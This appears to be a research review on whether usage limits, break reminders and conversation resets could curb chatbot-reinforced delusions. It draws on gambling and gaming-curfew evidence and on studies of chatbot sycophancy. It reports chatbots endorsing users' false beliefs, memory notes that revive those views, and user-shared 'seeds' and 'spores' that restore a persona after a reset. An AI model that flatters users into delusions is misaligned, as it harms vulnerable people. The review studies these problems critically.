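People can get round a limit in four ways. They can ignore limits that allow it, such as pop-up messages. They can wait it out, as Norwegian players did when they resumed betting minutes after a forced break. They can move to a venue or service that the limit does not cover. Or they can avoid being identified, so that whoever enforces the limit does not know it applies to them.

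The best evidence on how often people get round limits comes from gambling self-exclusion. In one scheme that let people ban themselves from many venues at once, Pickering and colleagues found that about a third of participants still gambled at one of those venues. The main reason people gave for complying was fear of embarrassment if staff recognised them, which a person alone with a phone does not have.

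A ban can still help people who sometimes break it. McCormick and colleagues found fewer symptoms of problem gambling six months after people excluded themselves. About a fifth had tried to get round the ban, and they improved less than the rest. In a study of two kinds of support for self-excluded gamblers, nobody abstained for the whole period, but both groups spent less time and money on gambling. Neither finding shows how much of the improvement came from the ban, since people tend to exclude themselves when their problems are at their worst and might have improved anyway.

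Short bans seem to do less for heavy gamblers. Luquiens and colleagues compared online poker players with a matched control group a year after the players' self-exclusions expired. Overall, the players who had excluded themselves spent less time and money than the controls. But heavier gamblers who chose a ban of under three months spent as much as their controls. In a separate seven-year study of poker players, more than two-thirds went back to gambling after their first self-exclusion.

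Casinos and relatives can also initiate a ban. Lischer and Schwarz studied people excluded in this way and people who had excluded themselves, and found that many kept gambling during the ban by visiting casinos in neighbouring jurisdictions. Gamblers in the multi-venue scheme most valued being able to exclude themselves from several places at once.

### When enforcement costs the enforcer money

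Some people get round limits because nobody tries hard to enforce them. Hayer and colleagues examined records of excluded gamblers and found that banned players could get in because venues did not check visitors properly. Staff responded appropriately to signs of problem gambling in only 7 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that a conflict between profit and protection may explain this, because enforcing a ban means turning away a customer who spends heavily. Another study in the review concludes that companies' voluntary protection programmes work only when no business interest is at stake, and that otherwise rules need to be mandatory and enforced.

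Social media companies face a similar conflict over tools that reduce the time people spend on their apps. When Instagram launched Take a Break, an optional reminder, in December 2021, it said that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Internal documents shown at a trial in August 2026 put the share of teenagers who used the feature at 1.8 per cent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*. Both figures can be true, because the first covers only teenagers who had already turned the reminders on. The first figure also doesn't show whether those teenagers took a break when a reminder appeared.

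Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that the teen safety feature had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". The New Indian Express's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026) adds that he said usage had since improved significantly. Instagram made the feature a default for teenagers' accounts in 2024. Europa Press's *Meta evitó activar por defecto una protección para adolescentes en Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta, Instagram's owner, had earlier decided against this to protect "key metrics".

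Default limits apply without users having to turn them on, but people can still ignore them. In March 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. GBH's *TikTok sets a new default screen time limit for teen users* (2023) reports that teenagers who reached the limit could continue by entering a passcode, which the company said would require them to make an active decision. Children under 13 needed a parent to enter the passcode, which gave them another half hour.

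In a complaint described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the state of Kentucky alleges that TikTok's own experiment found the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. That 1.4 per cent cut left the average 47 minutes above the supposed limit. Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to revisit the design if it reduced teenagers' use by more than 10 per cent, and that TikTok counted public trust gained through media coverage as one measure of success. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context. Kentucky's claims are allegations in a lawsuit, but the experimental result is specific and resembles what the Danish trials found for gambling pop-ups.

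The European Commission has reached a similar view of TikTok's tools. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes the app's time-management tools as "easy to dismiss" and says that parental controls require time and skill from parents. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Commission later made much the same criticisms of Meta. Both findings are preliminary.

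### China's limits on children's gaming

China has gone further than any company by limiting children's gaming by law. From November 2019, online games could let under-18s play for no more than an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and not at all between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

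*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used records from Unity, whose software many game developers use. The data covered seven billion hours of play, from 11 weeks before the first rule to 11 weeks after it. They came from 2.4 billion player profiles, which is more than China's population, so many people must have had several. The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. They later repeated the analysis for the 2021 rule.

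| Rule | Heavy play before (%) | Heavy play after (%) | Average weekly hours before | Average weekly hours after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| September 2021 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 1.29 | 1.51 |

Heavy play rose slightly after both changes. The rules probably did not cause the 2019 rise, because heavy play grew more over the same weeks in countries such as Belgium, Poland and Sweden.

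Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible reason heavy play did not fall is that the policy was ineffective. However, the rules applied only to children, and the records contain no ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playtime on its games in September 2020. If they made up a similar share of the heavy players in the Unity records, stopping all of them would have reduced heavy play only from 0.77 to 0.72 per cent. Comparisons between individual weeks before and after the 2019 rule varied by far more than that. Children's share may have been larger before the rule, but the study could still have missed a large fall in their play.

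The researchers offer two explanations for how children might have escaped the limits. They may have used adults' accounts, a known loophole. New game installations fell after the rule, from about 127 million a week to 119 million, which suggests that children did not open many new accounts, but borrowing an existing account would not affect that figure. Or children may have moved from large companies' games to those of small developers, who are harder to police and probably supply most of the Unity records. The researchers can't tell from the records whether children did either.

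*Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports more favourable results from a survey of 459 rural adolescents, who were questioned three times in the year from September 2021. Those who scored above a cut-off for smartphone addiction at the start reported playing 3.52 hours a week then and 2.63 hours a year later. Among the rest, the figure fell from 2.71 hours to 2.36. The paper concludes that the policies worked.

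The survey can't support that conclusion, because it had no comparison group of children exempt from the rules and its first round began only as the stricter rule took effect. The high scorers would probably have scored lower the second time anyway, since some had high scores partly by chance. Children may also under-report play they know is forbidden. Forty-five per cent of the high scorers did not own a smartphone, and Yang and colleagues note that some children play on relatives' phones or register with adults' identities. They also cite a report that children turn to short videos when they can't play games. If so, the limits would free little time for sleep or school.

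### South Korea's night-time ban

South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 am from November 2011 until it repealed the law in 2021. Older teenagers could still play, so they provide a comparison group, which the Chinese studies lack. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) compared survey answers collected between 2011 and 2015 from about 142,000 adolescents aged 15 or under and about 102,000 aged 16 or over.

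Relative to the older group, the younger group's daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes in 2012 and 3.2 minutes in 2013. By 2014 the difference was no longer significant, and in 2015 it was slightly reversed. The ban did not change internet addiction or hours of sleep. In *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) used two years of a similar national survey and estimated that the ban added 1.5 minutes of sleep. They also found a slight fall in internet addiction and a slight rise in the share of heavy internet users.

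These averages include everyone who was already asleep at midnight. If one child in fifty played through the night and the ban gave each of them an extra 75 minutes of sleep, the average would rise by a minute and a half. The studies therefore rule out a large benefit for adolescents in general, but not for the few who played all night. They also measure all internet use, so a child who stopped gaming and watched videos instead would show no change. A Korean study of gaming time itself, *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown*, found no effect either.

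### How chatbot users could respond

All four ways round a limit have counterparts in chatbots, and chatbot users can also open a new conversation within the same service. These methods differ in whether the earlier conversation continues to shape the replies.

| Response to a limit | In gambling or gaming | With a chatbot | Does the old conversation still shape the replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring it | Closing a pop-up message | Dismissing a break reminder | Yes |
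| Waiting it out | Betting again after a forced break | Returning to the same chat | Yes |
| Starting a new chat | No close equivalent | Avoiding a cap on each conversation | Partly, if the service has memory |
| Moving elsewhere | Using another casino or game | Using another company's chatbot | Only if the user brings it along |
| Evading identification | Playing on an adult's account | Using an account that the limit does not cover | Only if the user brings it along |

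Break reminders are the easiest to get round, since users can dismiss them with a click. TikTok's passcode took slightly more effort but made almost no difference to average use. A cap on the length of each conversation is little better. One person in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected had nearly a thousand conversations, and a cap might have led them to start more.

A cap on an account's total use is harder to escape. Chatbot companies can enforce one because they already count free users' messages, though Brooks could pay to lift that quota. Limits for children are harder to enforce because they also depend on age checks, and China's experience suggests that some children will borrow an adult's account.

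Chatbot companies that charge a flat fee may also have less reason than casinos to enforce a cap badly. But a company that is alone in imposing a strict cap risks losing its heaviest users to competitors, so companies would find it easier to accept a rule that covers every service.

### What leaving costs the user

A gambler who reaches a limit at one casino gives up very little by going to another, because his money is worth the same there and the games don't depend on his history. Trying a second chatbot may be even easier, since many are free, but the user leaves behind whatever the first one has stored about him. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will hardly notice, whereas someone who has spent months talking to a companion chatbot may feel that no other service offers the same companion, because a new one has no record of their shared history.

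A cap could therefore restrain attached users better than a casino's limit restrains gamblers, because their attachment gives them a strong reason not to switch to another chatbot. But it gives them an equally strong reason to return as soon as the cap allows. The stored conversation would still be there, so a cap would reduce their hours without separating them from the text that may be sustaining a false belief.

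Switching chatbots could help someone who is attached to an idea rather than to a particular chatbot. A gambler who bets at a second casino defeats the first casino's limit, but a second chatbot may disagree with the first. Brooks gave up his theory after he took it to Gemini. A user could also end up with a more agreeable chatbot. In the DelusionEval tests, Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviours more than four times as often as GPT-5.4. A strict cap on a cautious chatbot could do harm if it sends people to a less cautious one, and people who want agreement may well choose a chatbot that provides it.

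One way to reduce switching is to set the limit at a point that all services share. Riley and colleagues describe a study by Lakew of a tool that applied a gambler's budget at the payment stage, so it covered every site the gambler used. Most of the users Lakew interviewed did not consider their gambling harmful but still found the tool useful for planning. Lakew did not measure their gambling. The finding is encouraging because people who see no problem in their behaviour usually ignore such tools. Many chatbot conversations involve no payment, so the closest equivalent would be a limit on the phone or computer that adds up time across all chatbots. It would not cover a second device, and adult users would still have to choose to turn it on.

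## What a pause does to a belief, and what clearing the conversation does

Even a cap that nobody evades leaves the user's belief and the stored conversation in place. Premise 4, that what works on gambling works on beliefs, assumes that time away will still weaken the belief. There is little evidence for this. A therapy that teaches people to question their first conclusions may loosen paranoid beliefs somewhat, but it takes hours with a psychologist. The case for clearing the conversation is stronger because it changes the text the chatbot's replies depend on, but the chatbot's memory or the user can bring that text back.

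### Where the comparison with gambling breaks down

A gambler loses money only while betting, so an hour's break prevents an hour's losses unless he bets more later. But a false belief can do harm while the chatbot is switched off, because the person can act on it without sending another message. Allan Brooks acted on his by emailing security experts and telephoning the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, where, DT Next reports, he insisted that the person who answered write down his message. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man from upstate New York who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI.

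Brooks's belief also lasted through about twenty nights of short breaks from the chatbot. He spent 300 hours of the three weeks in conversation, which left nearly ten hours a day for everything else. That was too little for proper sleep, meals and a job, so his case doesn't show what a real rest would have done.

The comparison with gambling works better for harms that come directly from the hours spent. Someone who talks to a chatbot until five in the morning loses as much sleep as someone who gambles until five, and a limit that ends either session gives the person the same chance to go to bed.

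Another difference is that a slot machine's odds stay the same however long someone plays, while a chatbot's replies can get worse as a conversation grows, as Moore and colleagues found when they restored more of users' earlier conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a related change inside language models. The researchers had one model play the user in conversations on various subjects and tracked the other models' activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its reply. The activations moved furthest from those of a typical helpful assistant in conversations that were about philosophy or resembled therapy. This is a reason to end long conversations on such subjects rather than pause them with the context intact, because after a pause the user returns to the same altered chatbot.

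Unlike slot machines, chatbots can also be made better for their users. A casino can't stay in business by offering games that favour the player, so a regulator who wants to reduce losses has to reduce play. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, further exchanges with an impartial chatbot led users towards the truth. Limiting such a chatbot would cut off useful corrections, so the case for limits weakens as chatbots get better at disagreeing.

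Finally, the gambling pop-ups that corrected mistaken beliefs dealt with facts about chance that are the same for every player. A chatbot company can't write a standard message that refutes each user's private theory. At most, it can encourage users to question their theories.

### Teaching people to think more slowly

The most relevant research on slowing down comes from the treatment of paranoia. *Effects of SlowMo, a Blended Digital Therapy Targeting Reasoning, on Paranoia* (Garety, Ward and colleagues, 2021) tested SlowMo, a therapy that teaches people to notice when they are jumping to a frightening conclusion and to consider alternatives. The 361 participants had schizophrenia or a related psychosis and had felt distressing paranoia for at least three months. The researchers randomly assigned 181 to SlowMo plus usual care and 180 to usual care alone. SlowMo involved eight sessions with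 a psychologist over 12 weeks, supported by an app for use in daily life.

The main outcome was the score on a paranoia questionnaire at 24 weeks, on a scale from 32 to 160. The SlowMo group scored 5.3 points lower than the usual-care group after adjustment for starting scores, a small difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (d = 0.20, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.40). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. At 12 weeks, when the therapy ended, the difference was 8.1 points and statistically significant.

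The trial also measured participants' conviction in their delusions, which is closer to belief entrenchment. Most of the assessors who rated it did not know who had received the therapy. Conviction fell further in the SlowMo group, with an effect of 0.31 at 12 weeks and 0.43 at 24 weeks. Participants also estimated the chance that they were mistaken, and both groups began at about 35 per cent. The SlowMo group was at 49 per cent at 12 weeks and 45 per cent at 24 weeks, compared with 40 and 38 per cent in the other group.

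These results are encouraging, but they came from secondary measures, and the main measure missed its target. The usual-care group got no extra time with a psychologist, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention rather than the method.

The therapy may not have worked by making people decide more slowly. In the standard test the researchers used, people draw beads from a jar and guess which of two jars it is. Guessing after one or two beads counts as jumping to conclusions, and SlowMo made little difference to how many people did this. Changes in how far participants accepted that they might be mistaken statistically accounted for about 40 per cent of the therapy's effect on paranoia at 12 weeks and 56 per cent at 24 weeks. Reduced worry, which the therapy did not directly target, accounted for a similar share. These changes may partly be results of lower paranoia rather than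 causes.

A forced break gives users time but doesn't teach them the skills that SlowMo does. According to *Bridging the Digital Divide in Psychological Therapies*, slowing down in SlowMo means considering how mood and past experiences might be affecting a judgement, and looking for safer explanations. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half hours learning to do this with a psychologist. More than half had been in contact with mental health services for over ten years, so their beliefs may have been harder to change than one formed in three weeks. But if that much expert help produced a nine-point change in how likely people thought they were to be wrong, it would be surprising if a fifteen-minute break did as much.

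### Sleep and other people

Better sleep may help in its own right. *The service user experience of SlowMo therapy* cites small to moderate reductions in paranoia from brief therapies that target sleep, worry or how people see themselves. Those therapies treated the problem directly, whereas a chatbot limit only removes one reason for staying up. South Korea's night-time gaming ban hardly changed adolescents' average sleep. To improve sleep, closing the chatbot overnight makes more sense than imposing a fifteen-minute break at three in the morning.

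A pause also gives the user a chance to talk to other people. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that friends, relatives and clinicians can raise doubts and offer other points of view, while a chatbot tends to adapt to the user's interpretation. Brooks became less certain when the authorities he had contacted did not reply, and he stopped believing after Gemini's answer. James still believed he had to rescue ChatGPT when he read about Brooks in the New York Times, and he recognised himself within a few paragraphs. He now helps run a support group of about 200 people, where he values that people disagree and don't reply at once.

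New information from outside the conversation changed both men's minds. Time away may have made them more likely to come across it, or to take it seriously. But both joined a support group after recovering, so their stories don't show how often outside information works.

A pause also doesn't ensure that the user talks to anyone, or that the person they talk to disagrees. James described his plan as a "top secret mission", and his friends did not know how deeply he was involved. Brooks told his best friend to keep the discovery secret, and that friend had earlier told Brooks he might be onto something. *The Dynamics of Delusion* notes that directly contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so even a sceptical friend may not change the user's mind.

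### Whether spacing could strengthen a belief

A limit might conceivably make matters worse by spreading the same conversation over more days. At two hours a day, Brooks's 300 hours would have taken 150 days. People generally remember material better when they study it in spaced sessions. They also tend to rate statements as truer when they have seen them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Udry and Barber conclude in *The illusory truth effect* (2024) that repetition increases belief even in conspiracy theories and in claims that contradict what people already know.

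In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Henderson, Simons and Barr tested whether the effect of repetition on belief changes over time. They showed British adults trivia statements that few people would know to be true or false. The participants then rated a mixture of repeated and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), some immediately and others after a day, a week or a month. Among the 567 people in the analysis, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap appeared at all four intervals but shrank as the delay grew.

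Repetition had the most effect when it came soonest, which is evidence against the worry about spacing. Earlier results were mixed, however. Henderson and colleagues cite one study that found an effect after a week but none after ten minutes, and another that found a larger effect after a few minutes than after a week. Their own experiment repeated each statement only once, so it can't show what happens when someone hears the same claim every evening for months. The participants also had no stake in the trivia, and the average shift was less than half a point. Some of the effect remained after a month, which may be the finding most relevant to breaks because it suggests that a break of a few hours would not undo it.

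How people process a claim while reading it may matter more than the interval. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes an experiment in which repetition had less effect on people who judged whether advertising statements were true than on people who rated how easy the statements were to understand. A break reminder with the question "How could you check this?" might therefore help more than one that suggested a rest. But in a related experiment, checking facts helped only when people knew enough to check them. Brooks did not know enough mathematics to test his theory, so he kept asking ChatGPT.

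### Four paths of influence

All the evidence on pauses concerns the user, but *The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Mehta, Moore and colleagues, offers a way to think about the chatbot's side. It presents a statistical model, built from the labelled logs of the 19 harmed users, that predicts from earlier messages whether the next one will endorse a delusion. The model includes four paths of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages is called self-consistency.

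For the chatbot's replies, the model has this form:

log-odds of a delusional reply = α + β₁ × *z*₁ + β₂ × *z*₂

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that the reply is delusional divided by the chance that it is not. The baseline α applies when no earlier delusional message has any influence. *z*₁ and *z*₂ are running totals of the influence from the user's messages and from the chatbot's own, and β₁ and β₂ set how strongly each total counts. A total grows with each delusional message and shrinks at every turn:

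new *z* = *e*^−λ × (old *z* + number of new delusional messages)

A larger λ means the influence fades faster. The half-life is the number of turns the influenced speaker takes before half of the influence is gone. The table's second-to-last column shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that the influenced speaker's next message is delusional. The last column shows how much each path added to the log-odds on average in the actual conversations.

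| Path | Strength (β) | Decay per turn (λ) | Half-life (turns) | Odds of next message multiplied by | Average addition to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 0.39 |

The strength of 5.68 overstates the user's influence on the chatbot, because the formula applies the decay before a message has any effect. The user's message therefore has a first effect of 5.68 × *e*^−1.51, or about 1.25, compared with 0.95 for one of the chatbot's own delusional replies. By the second reply, the user's message adds only 0.28, while the chatbot's earlier reply still adds 0.73.

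The influence of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones fades slowly, so the effects build up. This influence raised the odds of a delusional reply more than sevenfold for about a quarter of the chatbots' messages. Users' influence on themselves was that strong for fewer than 3 per cent of users' messages.

### A worked example

Leaving aside anything the user contributes, suppose a chatbot with average baseline log-odds (−2.57), strength (1.25) and decay (0.27) writes three delusional replies in a row. Each reply adds 1 to a running total, which is then multiplied by *e*^−0.27, or about 0.763. The total is 0.763 × (0 + 1) = 0.763 after the first reply, 0.763 × (0.763 + 1) = 1.346 after the second and 0.763 × (1.346 + 1) = 1.791 after the third.

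| Delusional replies so far | Running total (*z*) | Log-odds for the next reply | Chance that the next reply is delusional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.57 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.763 | −1.62 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.346 | −0.89 | 29 |
| 3 | 1.791 | −0.33 | 42 |

In the model, the chance of another delusional reply falls again only as the conversation continues without more delusional messages. After ten ordinary replies in a row, it would be about 8 per cent. But after three delusional replies, the chance that the next ten are all free of delusion is only about 13 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent in a new conversation.

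Suppose the user takes a break after the third delusional reply. The model counts turns rather than time, so the chance is still 42 per cent when the user returns to the same chat an hour or a week later. If the user starts a new conversation instead, the running totals return to zero and the chance falls to 7 per cent.

### What the model can and can't show

Resetting the conversation seems clearly better than pausing it in the model, but the researchers built both results in by counting decay in turns and starting every conversation from zero. Counting decay in turns is reasonable for the chatbot, because the language model does not change while the user is away. It is less reasonable for the user, who might sleep or have second thoughts. The logs appear to include timestamps, so the researchers could check whether users' messages are less delusional after a long gap.

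Starting from zero is reasonable for a chatbot without memory, but the model also drops the influence of the user's earlier beliefs whenever he opens a new conversation. A person who believes he has broken the world's encryption will still believe it when he starts a new chat. Chandra and colleagues found that simulated users who began with less confidence in the truth were more likely to spiral, so someone who returns half convinced remains at higher risk even if the chatbot's history has been cleared.

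The model does not prove causation. A version that allowed chatbots to influence users fitted the data much better than one that did not, so the chatbots' messages help predict what users write next. But a third factor could produce the same pattern. For example, once a conversation turns to a theory of everything, the subject itself may lead both user and chatbot to write delusional messages for a while. The system that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike than they should be.

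The researchers also did not model the effect of a chatbot correcting the user, which might change the conversation without a pause or reset. All 19 people had experienced fairly severe delusional episodes, so the values in the table may not apply to other users.

*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites separate evidence from SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues, which found that a chatbot that gives in to a user's claim often keeps agreeing in later turns. Together with DelusionEval's results on longer histories, this makes it very plausible that removing a delusional history improves the next reply, whether or not the model's exact figures are right.

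### Memory that survives a reset

Even the short notes that a chatbot's memory keeps about a user can undermine a reset. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken view on a scientific, medical or moral question. They then asked a model the same question, giving it either no earlier conversation, the whole conversation, or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it.

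The researchers measured sycophancy by counting how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Switched on science and medicine (%) | Switched on moral questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| The whole earlier conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
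| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

On moral questions, Mem0's notes averaged 47 tokens, or a few dozen words, but caused about seven times as many wrong answers as the whole conversation did. This is probably because the extraction kept the user's opinion and dropped the assistant's correction. Mem0's result hardly changed when the researchers made the assistant openly critical of the mistaken view, but it fell from 42.1 to 6.9 per cent when the simulated user also admitted the mistake. Someone who takes a break in the middle of a delusional spiral hasn't admitted a mistake, so such notes would probably preserve the belief.

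Bensal and colleagues tested memory systems that developers add to their own products, and ChatGPT's memory may behave differently. In a delusional spiral, giving the chatbot the full conversation might also be worse than giving it the notes, because its earlier replies would contain endorsements instead of corrections. The researchers reduced sycophancy by storing the assistant's messages too, or by summarising the whole conversation, so companies may be able to keep memory with less sycophancy.

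*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without the students' context, and had another model judge whether the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the student increased excessive agreement by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although Llama became 25 per cent more agreeable when given the actual conversations.

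Some models became more agreeable even when the earlier conversation was artificial and had nothing to do with the student. The increase was 15 per cent for Llama and 9 per cent for Gemini. A full reset would remove both this effect and that of the user's own opinions. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests some models may not need a reset to prevent this kind of flattery, though giving advice about everyday disputes is a much milder test than responding to a delusion.

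Clearing a conversation to remove a delusion may also remove signs that the person is unwell, such as a mention of suicide or of four nights without sleep. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help more often as conversations went on. A chatbot with no access to the earlier messages would have to notice the problem again. A company could keep a note of the danger and discard the delusional content, but someone would have to test whether the note brought back the delusion.

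### When the user brings the conversation back

A user can partly undo a reset by repeating the story. In the model by Mehta and colleagues, one delusional message from the user in a new chat raises the chance of a delusional reply from 7 to about 21 per cent. The same message after three delusional replies in the old chat would raise it from 42 to about 72 per cent. These figures suggest that a reset still helps a user who returns with the same belief, because the chatbot's earlier agreement no longer influences its replies.

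The benefit probably shrinks if the user pastes in the old conversation. In the New York Times test, Claude and Gemini both continued Brooks's story when given excerpts. But the reporters used the developer interface, which let them present ChatGPT's replies as the model's own earlier turns. Text pasted into a new chat is part of the user's message, and a model may be more likely to disagree with that than with what looks like its own earlier reply. The test doesn't show whether this happens.

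Some users restore a lost chatbot personality on purpose. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes "seeds", prompts that people share online because they are supposed to bring out a mystical persona in a chatbot. It reports that a few were tried with ChatGPT-5 and about half worked. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes "spores", collections of information about a particular persona that allow it to reappear. A company could stop its own software from carrying a persona into a new chat, but a user who keeps a spore can use a single message to restore much of what the reset removed.

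## Breaks, caps and friction tried with chatbot users

Good trials with chatbot users would make the comparison with gambling unnecessary. Companies have introduced reminders and caps but have published almost nothing about the results. Researchers have tested the effects of two weeks without AI, small obstacles added to each exchange, and companion chatbots that plead with users not to leave. None of these experiments measured false beliefs, and no published trial of reminders, caps or delayed replies seems to have done so.

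### Microsoft's cap on Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft put a very strict cap on the length of conversations with the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, because it was worried about the chatbot's behaviour rather than users' health. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the chatbot's first week, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. The company said this was partly because very long sessions can confuse the model.

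In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 a day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic and clear the context. Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Allan Brooks and ChatGPT had about 240 exchanges a day. With a limit of 50 a day and five per conversation, the same total would have taken more than three months, and each reply could have drawn on at most four earlier exchanges unless Brooks repeated older ones himself.

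Microsoft soon relaxed the cap. After complaints on social media, it raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported that by June 2023 the limits were 30 turns a session and 300 a day. A limit of 300 a day would not have stopped Brooks on an average day.

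Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* reports that the company dropped the daily limit for free users soon after announcing a paid version. Microsoft's *Features in Copilot*, an undated comparison from when Copilot ran on GPT-4, lists 30 turns per chat for people without a subscription and no limit for subscribers. Microsoft now tells free users that chat is subject to capacity and limits, and that they can pay or come back later if they reach one. Microsoft first capped chats to control the chatbot, but the cap has since become a usage quota like the one Brooks paid to lift.

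Microsoft does not seem to have published figures on whether the cap made strange replies rarer, or on what people did after their fifth turn. It was also improving the model during the same months, so it would be hard to tell how much of any improvement came from the cap.

### OpenAI's reminder and Character.AI's ban

When OpenAI introduced its break reminder on 4 August 2025, it said the reminder would appear during "long sessions" but did not say how long. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* noted that the company had not announced how often users would see it. OpenAI does not seem to have since published a trigger time or any figures on how many people stop chatting when they see it. The company said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminder appears, so the current version may differ from the original.

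ChatGPT's break reminder has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Clicks on the second could show whether people like the reminder, but not whether they take a break. OpenAI could easily test whether the reminder leads to more breaks by withholding it from a random share of long sessions. The gambling site win2day needed only a few thousand long sessions to detect the small effect of its pop-up message, and ChatGPT's users were sending more than three billion messages a day when the reminder was introduced.

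OpenAI has also developed a safeguard that responds to what people write instead of how long they spend writing. OpenAI says ChatGPT keeps "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. These notes could preserve evidence of danger after a context reset, but they are meant for rare, high-risk situations, and many false beliefs would not qualify.

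Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in December 2024 that it would show users a notice after an hour on the platform. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit their chat time until then, initially to two hours a day. If its age checks work, researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change, much as the Korean studies of the night-time gaming ban compared younger and older teenagers. They would learn little from a fall in use of Character.AI alone, since teenagers can move to other chatbots.

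### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day.

Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked their ChatGPT accounts for new messages from any device. The extension could not detect use of other companies' apps on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it.

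The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group. The loneliness figures compare several surveys with the one taken beforehand, except in the second row.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | Yes |
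| Social support | 0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | 0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The 14-day group's emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly either. The fall in loneliness during the trial was only half the size of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to. But the daily surveys are consistent with the fall in loneliness, as the gap in social contact between the two groups widened over the fortnight. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 8 per cent of the 14-day group mentioned turning to other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes.

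These results give some support to the hope that people who spend time away from a chatbot will talk to others, who might question a false belief. But the increase in contact was modest even after two weeks without one, and a fifteen-minute break would probably produce a much smaller increase.

The trial did not measure false beliefs. About 84 per cent of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection.

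The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded those most attached to a chatbot. Brooks, who was paying to continue, would probably have refused.

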